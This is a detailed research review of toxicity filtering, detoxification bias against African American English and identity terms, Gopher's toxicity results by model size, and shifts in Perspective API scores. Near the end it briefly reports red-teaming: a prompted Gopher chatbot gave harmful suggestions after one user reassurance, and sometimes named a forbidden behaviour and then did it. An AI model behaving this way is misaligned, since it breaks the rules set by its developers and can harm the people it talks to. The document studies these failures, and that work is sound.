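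Very little of the overall rise in loss came from toxic documents. They make up 0.6% of C4, so even a rise of 0.9 in their loss adds only about 0.005 to the average. The table implies that documents scoring between 0.1 and 0.5, which Perspective rates as more likely harmless than toxic, hold a little over half of the tokens and account for about 0.2 of the 0.29 rise.

The milder filters offered a much better trade-off. Train-filter@0.2 had 60% of the strictest filter's effect on toxic text (loss rose by 0.54 instead of 0.90) but raised overall loss by only about a sixth as much. Loss on the least toxic documents hardly changed until the cutoff went from 0.1 to 0.05, when it jumped from 2.32 to 2.47. This last step removed 131 million documents that scored between 0.05 and 0.1, all of them from the least toxic band. Some of the increase may come from having less text.

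The model trained with the strictest filter did worse on LAMBADA than its loss would suggest. In this test, a model must predict the last word of a passage from a novel, and the passages are chosen so that the final sentence alone is not enough to guess it. Accuracy fell from 50.1% for the standard model to 48.5%, 43.9% and 34.9% as the filter got stricter. The 417-million-parameter model scored 41.9%, seven points above the model with the strictest filter, although the two had nearly the same loss on C4. A likely reason is that the strictest filter, set at 0.05, removed much of the narrative writing that would have helped with LAMBADA, since Prabhumoye and colleagues found that books and stories score as toxic far more often than reference text.

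Human raters saw almost no drop in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency with the prompt. This is compatible with the loss and LAMBADA results, which measure how well a model predicts existing text. The raters read only text the model generated, and a model with a narrower range can still write fluently within it. The ratings were also close to the maximum for every model, and Welbl and colleagues report no ratings for the 417-million-parameter model, so it isn't clear that raters would have noticed a decline of this size.

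### When a higher loss on toxic text is a cost

DeepMind reports that the strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on documents scoring below 0.1 and by 34% on those scoring 0.5 or more. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the corresponding increases in perplexity are larger, at 19% and 146%.

For a model used only to generate text, the increase in loss on toxic text is intended. A model that gives insults a low probability will seldom produce them, and it will necessarily have a high loss on text full of insults.

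But a language model uses the same probabilities to interpret text as to generate it. A developer might want it to sort abusive comments for a moderator, summarise a harassment complaint, or reply sensibly to someone who quotes a threat they received. For these uses, unfamiliarity with abuse is a defect. The high-scoring band also contains documents that aren't abusive, because Perspective makes mistakes and because a news report can quote a slur. A higher loss on those documents is a drawback for nearly any use.

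Welbl and colleagues trained PPLM's small toxicity classifier on the standard model's activations, and again on those of train-filter@0.05. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of toxic comments flagged), fell from 0.78 to 0.73. If precision equalled recall in each case, the share of toxic comments missed rose from 22% to 27%.

This drop is modest for a model that had never trained on a document scoring above 0.05. The classifier learned what counts as toxic from labelled comments, so it needed only a general representation of the words from the language model, which apparently could still provide one fairly well. Welbl and colleagues warn that the drop could hurt methods such as self-debiasing, in which a model recognises toxic text without a separate classifier. The effect on those methods may be larger than this test suggests, since they have no labelled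 comments to learn from.

### Text about women and about ethnic groups

Welbl and colleagues tested whether losses were greater for text about some groups than others, using BOLD, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences about people. They took 3,204 sentences about male and female actors and 7,657 about European, African, Asian and Hispanic Americans. The sentences are grouped by Wikipedia's records of whom each article is about, which avoids errors such as a keyword like "black" matching a colour.

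The standard model had nearly the same loss for men and women, at 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss gap was larger for women at every cutoff. Among the ethnic groups, Welbl and colleagues found the largest gap for Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans. They published the gaps as bar charts without printing the values, so only their order is clear.

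The sentences are encyclopaedic and almost never offensive, so the extra loss can't be defended as an intended effect of removing abuse. Although filtering hurt the model more on text about Hispanic Americans, it seems unlikely to have made that the model's worst group. The standard model had its lowest loss on that group, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. To reverse that order, filtering would have to raise the loss for Hispanic Americans by over 0.22 more than for European Americans, and the strictest filter raised the loss on Wikipedia articles as a whole by only 0.27.

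Welbl and colleagues attribute the gaps to the classifier's bias passing into the language model. That is plausible, but it depends on how many C4 documents about each group the filters removed, which they do not report. Web pages about actresses might also contain more sexual remarks than pages about actors, so even an accurate classifier would remove more of them. Either way, the model would be worse at modelling text about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit found that Perspective removed mentions of men and women at nearly the same rate. This does not contradict DeepMind's result, because the audit used a cutoff of 0.8 and most of the text DeepMind removed scored far lower.

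### Tweets in African American English

To test dialect, Welbl and colleagues sampled 10,000 tweets from the AAE and WAE parts of Blodgett and colleagues' collection. Filtering raised the loss on both, and raised it more on AAE at every cutoff. Again, they published only a chart of the results.

The standard model was already much worse at AAE, with a loss of 5.53 (a perplexity of about 252) against 4.77 (about 118). Welbl and colleagues attribute the difference to the scarcity of AAE in C4, where the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents labelled AAE. Unusual spelling must also account for some of it. The filters widened the gap, and a dialect gap also appeared in DeepMind's later, much larger Gopher models.

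The likely cause is how Perspective scores the dialect. AAE tweets scored above 0.5 nearly twice as often as WAE tweets. The average score was 0.36 for AAE and 0.26 for WAE, both above 0.2, DeepMind's mildest cutoff. Many individual tweets may have scored lower than the average, but it seems that a web page written like a typical tweet in either dialect stood a good chance of removal. Some of the loss on AAE may therefore be a loss on casual writing in general, with the dialect difference adding to it.

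Other classifiers have the same tendency. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets in 2019, and all five were substantially more likely to predict abuse for tweets in AAE. Replacing Perspective with a classifier trained on similar annotations would probably produce a similar dialect gap.

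### Four detoxification methods on GPT-2

A few months before DeepMind's work appeared, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* reported the same kind of damage from other methods. Xu and colleagues, at Berkeley and the University of Washington, started from the medium-sized GPT-2, which had already gone through pretraining on unfiltered text, and tried four ways of making it less toxic:

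- Further training on non-toxic comments, much as Gehman and colleagues had done with web pages.
- PPLM, which DeepMind also tested.
- GeDi, which combines GPT-2's probabilities for the next token with those of a smaller language model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering, which generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four used CivilComments, the Jigsaw dataset also used to train DeepMind's BERT classifier. Xu and colleagues left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, because the annotators disagreed too much about them.

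They tested the models on pairs of tweets with the same content, one in AAE and one in WAE. This is a better comparison than DeepMind's, in which the AAE and WAE tweets were by different people about different things. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing any of 26 identity terms, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "Mexican", and used Perspective to separate the toxic tweets from the rest. The table gives the perplexity on each set, with the increase over ordinary GPT-2 as a multiple in brackets. It omits output filtering, which doesn't change the model's own probabilities.

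| Tweets | GPT-2 | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, WAE | 70 | 222 (3.2) | 160 (2.3) | 202 (2.9) |
| Non-toxic, WAE | 62 | 156 (2.5) | 133 (2.1) | 95 (1.5) |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 (2.8) | 425 (2.2) | 328 (1.7) |
| Non-toxic, with identity terms | 129 | 425 (3.3) | 555 (4.3) | 384 (3.0) |

Most strikingly, the last row shows that under every method, perplexity rose at least as steeply on harmless tweets with identity terms as on toxic tweets. PPLM raised it by a factor of 4.3 on the harmless tweets and 2.3 on the toxic ones, so it suppressed mentions of minorities more than it suppressed abuse.

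For AAE the evidence in this table is weaker than Xu and colleagues make it sound. They call the increase in perplexity disproportionately large, and further training did add 347 points for AAE and only 94 for WAE. But perplexity on AAE was three times as high to begin with, so an equal loss gap would also have added three times as many points. The loss gap is larger for AAE by 0.11 with further training, 0.03 with PPLM and 0.10 with GeDi. These differences are small next to the gaps themselves, which run from 0.43 to 1.03. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the rise for both dialects comes from the training data, since comments on news sites are unlike tweets.

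Stronger detoxification made the dialect difference much larger. GeDi has a weight that sets how far the small model can override GPT-2. As Xu and colleagues raised it from zero, the ratio of AAE perplexity to WAE perplexity went from 3.1 to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5. A few tokens with a probability near zero are enough to produce a ratio that high, so it doesn't mean the model was hundreds of times worse at AAE in practice. At GeDi's recommended weight, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the table uses one hundredth of that weight. The ratio still rose with each increase in the weight, which agrees with DeepMind's finding that stricter filters increased the damage.

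### What crowd workers thought of the continuations

Xu and colleagues also had people compare the models' writing, because perplexity does not measure whether users would notice a difference. They cut 50 tweets of each dialect in half, had the models add 30 tokens, and showed crowd workers each continuation beside one from ordinary GPT-2. Three workers judged which text in each pair was less toxic, more fluent, closer to the topic and closer to the prompt in style.

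The workers found all the detoxified models less toxic than GPT-2, though output filtering helped little because GPT-2 seldom wrote even one harmless continuation of a toxic prompt. But in more than 80% of judgments, they said GPT-2 stayed on topic better than GeDi, and they found only the model with further training to be as fluent as GPT-2.

After AAE prompts, quality was lower again on all three measures, and the models were especially likely to change the subject. In one prompt, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. PPLM continued the confrontation when the prompt was in WAE, but its text for the AAE version moved on to the subjects of heaven and Michigan. GeDi's text for the AAE version was close to gibberish.

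Workers preferred GeDi for topic half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. With 50 prompts per dialect, a fall from 20% to 10% would be about 1.4 standard errors, so this difference could be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurs across methods and measures, although they all share the same 100 prompts. DeepMind did not test its filtered models this way. Its raters judged the continuations of AAE tweets for toxicity, and Welbl and colleagues report quality ratings for the RealToxicityPrompts texts.

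### The explanation from biased labels

Xu and colleagues blame these losses on the labelled comments, which have the two biases described earlier: annotators mistake some AAE for abuse, and identity terms are overrepresented in toxic comments. A model trained only on the non-toxic comments is exposed to less of that language and partly forgets it, while a classifier trained on the labels steers the output away from it. If they are right, any method that uses the labels will do the same damage, and will do more when it is applied more strongly.

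They did not test this by correcting the labels and detoxifying GPT-2 again. They argue that the shared data is likely responsible because several quite different methods produced the same bias. Another possibility is that pushing a model away from its original training does the most harm where the model was already weakest. That would also explain the AAE results, since GPT-2 was weakest on AAE.

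GPT-2 was better at tweets with identity terms than at AAE, with a perplexity of 129 against 193, yet all three methods harmed the identity-term tweets much more. GPT-2's initial weakness on a type of text therefore fails to explain this harm, while biased labels explain it easily. The case for biased labels is good for identity terms and less settled for AAE.

More recent classifiers still make some of these mistakes. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles for *SLAyiNG*, a dataset of queer slang. The toxicity classifier used to build the Dolma corpus flagged 7.8% of them when scoring one sentence at a time, while a version of HateBERT, a classifier for hate speech, flagged 31.2%, so the choice of filter matters a good deal. Drag slang such as "throw shade" often scored as high as reclaimed slurs.

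It is harder to say how much this harms users. Xu and colleagues argue that speakers of AAE may have to switch to standard English to get good service, and that a system that won't discuss a group adds to the stigma against it, as when Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam. The case for harm is stronger when a model fails to understand a dialect than when it fails to write it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a model that can read AAE but never writes it might suit many of those users. A high loss on AAE, however, suggests trouble with both reading and writing it.

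### How a small loss gap can hide a missing topic

So far a large loss gap has served as evidence of damage. Welbl and colleagues warn against inferring from a small gap that there was little damage, and they prove a result about rejection to show why.

Suppose a system draws a text $x$ from a language model and accepts it with probability $c(x)$. If it rejects the text, it draws another, and it continues until it accepts one. Harmless texts have $c(x) = 1$. Texts that the classifier flags have a small acceptance probability $\varepsilon$, which can't be zero or the system might never stop. The probability that the system finally produces $x$ is

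$$p_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's own probability for the text and $Z$ is the average acceptance probability over everything the model writes. $Z$ is at most 1 and $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so $p_c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln p_c(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) \;-\; \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

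The loss per token can therefore rise by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$, however biased the classifier is.

Suppose a classifier flags every text about actresses, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and each text is 100 tokens long. The loss on those texts rises by at most $4.6/100$, or 0.046, which is less than the increase from the mildest training filter on C4 as a whole. But texts about actresses almost disappear from the model's output, falling from, say, 1% to about 0.01%. The increase in loss looks negligible because the penalty for a rejected text applies once to the whole text and is averaged over 100 tokens.

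An $\varepsilon$ of one in 100 million is effectively a ban, yet it raises the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.18. Welbl and colleagues used this value to calculate upper limits on the loss gap for the BOLD sentences. When the filter rejected anything scoring above a cutoff of 0.05, the limits were between 0.02 and 0.05 for all six groups. At a cutoff of 0.01, they were 0.27 for male actors and 0.30 for female actors; they were 0.21 for both European and Asian Americans, 0.24 for African Americans and 0.30 for Hispanic Americans.

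The gap in loss gives a rough estimate of the share of sentences such a filter blocks. Each blocked sentence adds 18.4 to the total loss, so the share blocked is the gap times the average sentence length in tokens, divided by 18.4. If the sentences average 25 tokens, a gap of 0.30 means that the filter blocks about 41% of the sentences about Hispanic Americans, and a gap of 0.21 means that it blocks about 29% of those about European Americans. The difference of 0.09 in loss therefore corresponds to a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share of sentences blocked, which is a substantial difference in what a system is allowed to write about two ethnic groups.

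The proof covers only the rejection of model outputs. A training filter with a fixed cutoff never accepts a document above it, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and there is no bound. Welbl and colleagues still extend the warning to training filters with a thought experiment. They imagine a language model that reproduces its training data perfectly. Rejecting its toxic outputs and training a new model on the rest is the same as filtering the original data. If the new model imitated the rejection system exactly, it would have the same small loss gaps and the same missing topics. Real training is less exact, so the new model could be more or less biased than that system.

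A model trained on filtered text might rarely write about a subject unprompted but still continue competently once a prompt has introduced it. Loss on documents about that subject would barely reflect the change. DeepMind's gaps for women, Hispanic Americans and AAE are therefore good evidence of harm, but filtering could affect what the models write about more than the gaps indicate. Counting how often each group appears in the models' unprompted writing would be a more direct test.

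### Whether a less biased classifier would help

Welbl and colleagues do not think the trade-off is inevitable. They expect that future work on less biased classifiers could reduce it, and they recommend that developers measure loss gaps for different topics and dialects alongside toxicity. Xu and colleagues hope for better labels, such as those from annotators who know which dialect they are reading, but they note that such labels cost more and that existing techniques for training fair classifiers on biased data are "far from perfect".

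Another remedy is to add text rather than just remove less of it. Veloso and colleagues further trained a small language model on their harmless slang sentences, and its bias score on a test of prejudice against queer people improved for every group tested.

A fairer classifier would help most with documents that score high only because of a dialect or an identity term. It would do less to prevent the general loss of ability, because most of the documents removed by a cutoff of 0.05 are harmless even when the scores are accurate.

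## Gopher's toxicity and dialect results across model sizes

DeepMind's filtered models all had 1.4 billion parameters, so studying how toxicity changes with size requires a different set of models. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), from a second DeepMind project, describes six models ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind trained each on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, MassiveText, so most differences between them should come from size.

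In the paper, published in December 2021, Rae and colleagues measure toxicity but "do not explore mitigation strategies". But Welbl, Glaese and others from the filtering study also worked on Gopher, and their earlier results influenced what DeepMind left in the training data.

### What DeepMind removed from MassiveText

MassiveText holds 2.35 billion documents. MassiveWeb, a set of web pages that DeepMind gathered itself, supplied 48% of the training text. Books supplied 27%, news articles and C4 10% each, code 3% and Wikipedia 2%.

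To filter offensive material, DeepMind used only SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit pages, and applied it only to MassiveWeb. Rae and colleagues preferred SafeSearch, which combines several signals about a page, to a word list because Dodge and colleagues had found that word lists remove a disproportionate amount of inoffensive text associated with minorities. They also feared that a classifier trained to keep pages resembling Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit could erase some dialects, so they used simple rules instead. For example, a page needed between 50 and 100,000 words and at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with".

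A tenth of Gopher's training text came from C4 and had still been filtered with C4's blocklist of words. Rae and colleagues report no audit of the pages that SafeSearch removed, so it is unknown whether SafeSearch was fairer to dialects and minorities than the blocklist was.

Gopher's developers deliberately left other toxic text in the training data. In the dataset's documentation, they explain that some applications need a model that can recognise abuse, and that filtering can introduce new biases against marginalised groups, citing Welbl and colleagues for the second reason.

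DeepMind used Perspective to measure the toxicity of Gopher's training text and of the models' output. This may be why Stranisci and Hardmeier write in a later survey that Perspective was "used during the training" of Gopher. They also list Gopher among the models whose developers kept web pages resembling trusted sources. Gopher's data appendix contradicts both of the survey's statements.

By that measure, MassiveText was fairly low in toxicity even without a toxicity filter. Only 0.8% of random passages of up to 100 tokens scored 0.5 or more. Among whole documents, 0.6% did, the same as for C4 and far below the 4.3% that Gehman and colleagues found for GPT-2's training data.

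### Larger models follow the tone of a prompt

Rae and colleagues took 10% of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, about 10,000, and had each model write 25 continuations of each, up to 100 tokens long. They also collected 25,000 unprompted texts from each model and scored all the texts with Perspective.

Continuations were more toxic when prompts were more toxic, and this effect grew with model size until it levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. At every size, continuations were almost always less toxic on average than their prompts.

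One prompt accused a politician of being a racist and a sexist. The smallest model continued it with a muddled passage about the New York police, which scored 0.10 for toxicity. The model with 1.4 billion parameters added more accusations and scored 0.59, and Gopher produced a fluent list of them. The smallest model scored low because it failed to stay on topic, not because it was safer.

The standard benchmark scores are less clear. The table gives the probability of toxicity, including results for two models that DeepMind tested for comparison.

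| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 117 million | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 417 million | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 1.4 billion, trained on C4 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

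After a prompt, the toxicity score of the most toxic of 25 continuations rises with model size up to 1.4 billion parameters, drops at 7.1 billion and then rises slightly. Rae and colleagues see no clear trend. The claim that larger models respond to toxic prompts with more toxicity therefore depends on average scores.

Average toxicity can rise with model size even if the worst of 25 continuations changes little. A small model's output is erratic, so 25 attempts at continuing a toxic prompt will usually include a toxic one. A large model may produce toxic continuations more consistently, which raises the average without making the worst one much more toxic. The probability of toxicity is also close to its maximum for toxic prompts. If all toxic prompts were alike, 0.85 for the smallest model and 0.89 for Gopher would mean that 7.3% and 8.5% of single continuations were toxic.

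Later work supports the finding about averages. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a benchmark of web text in 17 languages, includes a test of the Pythia models, an open family that, like Gopher's, varies in size but not in training data. Average toxicity after English prompts rose with size and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. Across unrelated models that had only been pretrained, size and toxicity were almost uncorrelated (0.015). Size seems to matter within a family, but it is of little use for predicting which of two unrelated models will be more toxic.

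### Toxicity without a prompt

When the models generated text without a prompt, toxicity did not increase with model size. Gopher's texts had an average toxicity score of 0.075 and the smallest model's had 0.079, both below the training text's average of 0.098. The share of texts scoring above 0.5 was 0.4% for Gopher, 0.6% for the smallest model and 0.8% for the training text. Rae and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model does not amplify the toxicity of its training data.

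That fits the idea that a language model imitates its training text, but the models may have scored lower than the training data because of the sampling method, which, as in the original benchmark, excluded the least likely tokens. Excluding those tokens tends to make rare kinds of writing rarer, and abuse was rare in MassiveText.

A few months later, DeepMind repeated the measurement on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that predicts text better than Gopher and was trained on the same collection of data in slightly different proportions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports an average toxicity score of 0.087 for Chinchilla's unprompted texts and 0.081 for Gopher's. The two published averages for Gopher, 0.075 and 0.081, differ by the same amount, so the difference between the models means very little. A model can become better at predicting text without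 producing more toxic text unprompted. The Chinchilla test didn't include toxic prompts, and it was with those prompts that size had mattered for Gopher.

### Whether data matters more than size

Rae and colleagues also state that the model trained on C4 was less toxic than every model trained on MassiveText. They infer that the choice of data has a large effect on toxicity, "likely larger than that of scale".

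The first statement is too strong. In the table, the C4 model ties with the smallest MassiveText model on non-toxic prompts and scores slightly higher on toxic ones. The 7.1-billion-parameter model matches the C4 model on toxic prompts and scores slightly lower on non-toxic ones. The fair comparison is with the MassiveText model of the same size, and the C4 model does score lower than that one in all three settings: 0.12 against 0.19 without a prompt, 0.87 against 0.91 on toxic prompts, and 0.37 against 0.44 on non-toxic prompts.

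But these gaps of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.07 are no larger than the spread among the six MassiveText models, which is 0.07, 0.06 and 0.08. On this evidence, switching from MassiveText to C4 mattered about as much as changing the model's size. Some of the spread may not come from size, because DeepMind trained only one model of each size and used much larger batches of text from 7.1 billion parameters upwards, where the scores drop. If chance or batch size can move a score by 0.08, a gap of 0.07 between two single models is weak evidence about the effect of their data.

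The comparison with GPT-2 is stronger evidence that training data matters. Without a prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.42, more than twice as high as the MassiveText model of nearly the same size, and a far larger share of its training documents was toxic. But after toxic prompts the two models were almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.91. Training data seems to strongly influence what a model writes without a prompt, but ordinary differences between web collections matter much less after a toxic one.

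C4's word blocklist may explain the C4 model's lower scores, since 90% of MassiveText's training text never went through it, but the two collections differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison. Books made up over a quarter of the MassiveText training text, and Perspective scored books and computer code higher than the other sources, though the high scores for code may just be classifier error. C4's filtering had also removed every line without end punctuation. A proper test of the blocklist would compare models trained on C4 with and without it.

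Perspective's scores for the documents don't help either, because C4 scored no less toxic than MassiveText. But counting documents could hide a difference, because a book of 120,000 tokens counts once, the same as a short web page.

### Recognising toxic text

Rae and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect toxicity without further training. They showed each model up to 20 comments from CivilComments, each followed by a question asking whether the text was rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable, and by the correct answer. They then asked the same question about a new comment and used the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the comment's toxicity score.

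With 20 examples, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76 on 10,000 unseen comments. The smaller models scored close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Purpose-built classifiers do far better than Gopher, but Rae and colleagues did not try to optimise the prompt's wording or examples.

Within this family, larger models were more likely to continue abusive text with more abuse, and better at recognising abuse. Rae and colleagues use this as an argument against removing toxic text before training. It is rather weak evidence for that, since larger models are better at most tasks and all six had the same training data. Welbl and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that a toxicity classifier built on a strictly filtered model missed somewhat more toxic comments than one built on the unfiltered model.

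Gopher's toxicity classifications were also uneven across social groups. On a second set of 10,000 comments, it did poorly at separating harmless comments about Muslims from toxic comments about other subjects, so it tended to classify text about Muslims as toxic. It also tended to miss toxic comments about atheists.

Perspective makes the first kind of mistake too. But DeepMind had not used Perspective to select Gopher's training text, so the bias must have come from elsewhere, such as the web text or the labelled examples. The web text seems more likely, because there were only 20 labelled examples, chosen at random, and few of them can have mentioned Muslims. Leaving toxic text in the training data avoids a filter's biases, but the model can still learn a similar bias from the text.

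### African American English

Rae and colleagues measured perplexity on tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had sorted into African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English (WAE). Perplexity was higher on AAE at every model size. It fell for both dialects as the models grew, but at roughly the same rate, so the gap did not close.

"The same rate" here refers to proportions. Suppose a small model has a perplexity of 400 on AAE and 200 on WAE, and a larger model halves both. (The numbers are invented, because the paper has only a chart.) The gap shrinks from 200 points to 100, but the larger model is still twice as perplexed by AAE. In terms of loss, the difference between the dialects stays exactly where it was:

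$$\ln 400 - \ln 200 = \ln 200 - \ln 100 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

A speaker of AAE would still get a better model by switching to the larger one. The disadvantage relative to other users would remain.

DeepMind avoided word lists and Wikipedia-like quality classifiers partly to protect dialects, but its models still performed far worse on AAE. This is consistent with the audits of C4, which found that AAE was very rare even before the blocklist was applied. It is unclear whether the gentler filtering helped, because Rae and colleagues did not compare their models' performance gap with that of the model trained on C4.

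### Adding a polite dialogue prompt

A language model that has only been pretrained does not hold a conversation. Gopher might respond to a question with a diary entry or a blog post. Rae and colleagues turned it into a chatbot without further training by placing about 800 tokens of text before each conversation. This text described an assistant "built to be respectful, polite and inclusive" and gave a sample conversation in which the assistant declined to share political opinions.

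Rae and colleagues then took 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 from each of four bands of toxicity, and presented them to the chatbot as messages from a user. From 117 million parameters upwards, the replies became slightly less toxic as model size increased, except in reply to the most toxic questions, where the scores stayed near those of the smallest model. They suggest that larger models may be better at following the instructions to be polite.

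However, the test changed the task as well as the politeness of the prompt. In the original benchmark, the model finishes someone's offensive sentence. Here it answered a complete question, and even a rude question can get a civil answer, so some of the improvement may come from the new task.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, is more convincing on this point because it used the same RealToxicityPrompts openings with and without a polite prompt. Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt, which consisted of 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, lowered toxicity. For toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became large at about 12 billion parameters. The study used a different classifier, so the effect doesn't depend on Perspective. The Anthropic researchers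 noted that methods designed to reduce toxicity, including filtering the training data, can lower automatic scores much further.

Perspective's lack of context also matters more in dialogue, where a reply of "Yes, I completely agree" can be harmless or vile depending on the remark before it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers looked for offensive replies from the same chatbot. They found that classifiers were too inaccurate when they ignored the earlier conversation, so they trained a version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model to judge replies in context. Perspective may therefore have missed some of the chatbot's toxicity, and possibly more of it in the larger models, which are better at responding to what a user has just said.

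### The case for dealing with toxicity after pretraining

Rae and colleagues believe that developers can address many of the harms of language models better after pretraining than before it. They make exceptions for leaks of private information and for poor performance for some languages and social groups, which they think developers can address during pretraining.

The Gopher paper argues that some problems are better fixed after pretraining, partly because this is faster. Training Gopher took 920 hours on 4,096 specialised chips, and a company will not repeat that each time it finds a mistake in a filter. It can change a prompt, a monitoring system or a round of post-training much sooner. The paper also argues that the right behaviour depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation system may have to reproduce it to be accurate.

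Even a single application may need one model both to write replies free of abuse and to judge whether replies are acceptable. The model has to be familiar with abuse to judge them. After pretraining, a developer can train a separate copy for each job. A filter applied before pretraining affects both jobs, and its mistakes also damage the model's handling of text by and about marginalised groups.

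These are good reasons to keep toxic text if later methods work well enough. DeepMind did not train a filtered version of Gopher, so the paper does not directly compare filtering with later methods. Developers can also combine the two. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, rejecting toxic outputs worked better on a model trained on strictly filtered data than on an unfiltered one. Rae and colleagues call the question empirical, and write that if later methods fail, the mistakes remain until someone trains a new model.

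The polite prompt failed when people or programs tried to defeat it. When asked how to make someone's life hell, the chatbot objected at first, but in one conversation it gave harmful suggestions after a single reassurance from the user. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* used Gopher to write the questions for an automated attack, which drew many kinds of offensive replies. Rae and colleagues reported that the chatbot sometimes mentioned the instruction forbidding a behaviour and then did it anyway. An average score on questions taken from web text is weak evidence of how a system will respond to such users.

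Prompting is a weak form of later mitigation, though, and DeepMind soon tried a stronger one. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to train Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla. They divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats, and asked people to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular rule. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations, less often than versions that relied on a prompt alone.

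Raters also agreed more when Glaese and colleagues asked about specific rules (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than when they asked whether a conversation was harmful in general (0.37). A developer who filters before pretraining usually has only a single toxicity score to work with.

Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions, which are close to what the toxicity studies measured. Glaese and colleagues had collected less training data for these rules, to protect the people who would have had to provoke and read the abuse. Like the training filters, human feedback reduced the behaviour it targeted but made the treatment of some social groups worse, because Sparrow became more likely to choose stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions.

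## Changes to the Perspective API and its use as both filter and judge

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, so the same text could get different scores in 2020 and 2023. This matters because DeepMind used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the models.

### The same prompts scored again in 2023

In February 2023, researchers at the AI company Cohere rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with Perspective and compared the new scores with those Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, though its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

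The full sentences, which Gehman and colleagues had spread evenly over the scale, moved even more.

| Perspective score of the full sentence | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Many of the largest changes were corrections. The score for a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that introduces arthropods as invertebrate animals fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that stopped counting as toxic. Some of the "toxic prompts" in the results from 2020 and 2021 were therefore harmless text that Perspective had wrongly scored as toxic. Most of the largest rises were for prompts with swearwords inside longer words, which the old version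 had missed. A prompt with "bullshitters" went from 0.10 to 0.78.

The increase in the service's leniency was probably smaller than the table suggests. A sentence could get into the top quarter because it was toxic or because the 2020 version had mistakenly scored it too high, and any new version that made different mistakes would lower the scores of the second group, even if it were no more lenient overall. But if the versions had differed only in their mistakes, more prompts should have moved up. Only 232 of 77,272 did, so the later version was very likely also more lenient.

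### Which comparisons survive a new version

Researchers often compare their own new scores with rival methods' scores copied from older publications. Pozzobon and colleagues found an example only months old in the paper on UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model's output during generation. UDDIA's published expected maximum toxicity was 0.332, but the same continuations scored 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues sent them to Perspective again. The UDDIA paper had compared its result with 2021 scores for other methods, so some of the apparent differences between methods came from the change in Perspective.

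They also rescored HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that had been running for about six months and then covered 37 language models. Its main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that Perspective flags as toxic. That share changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic), although its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

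A small change could move a model so far in the ranking because the models' scores were close together. After the rescoring, the models ranked 17th to 34th all scored between 8.3% and 10.1%. HELM uses five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, so each share has a standard error of at least 0.4 percentage points from chance alone, and many of those ranks meant little even before the rescoring. The least toxic models hardly moved.

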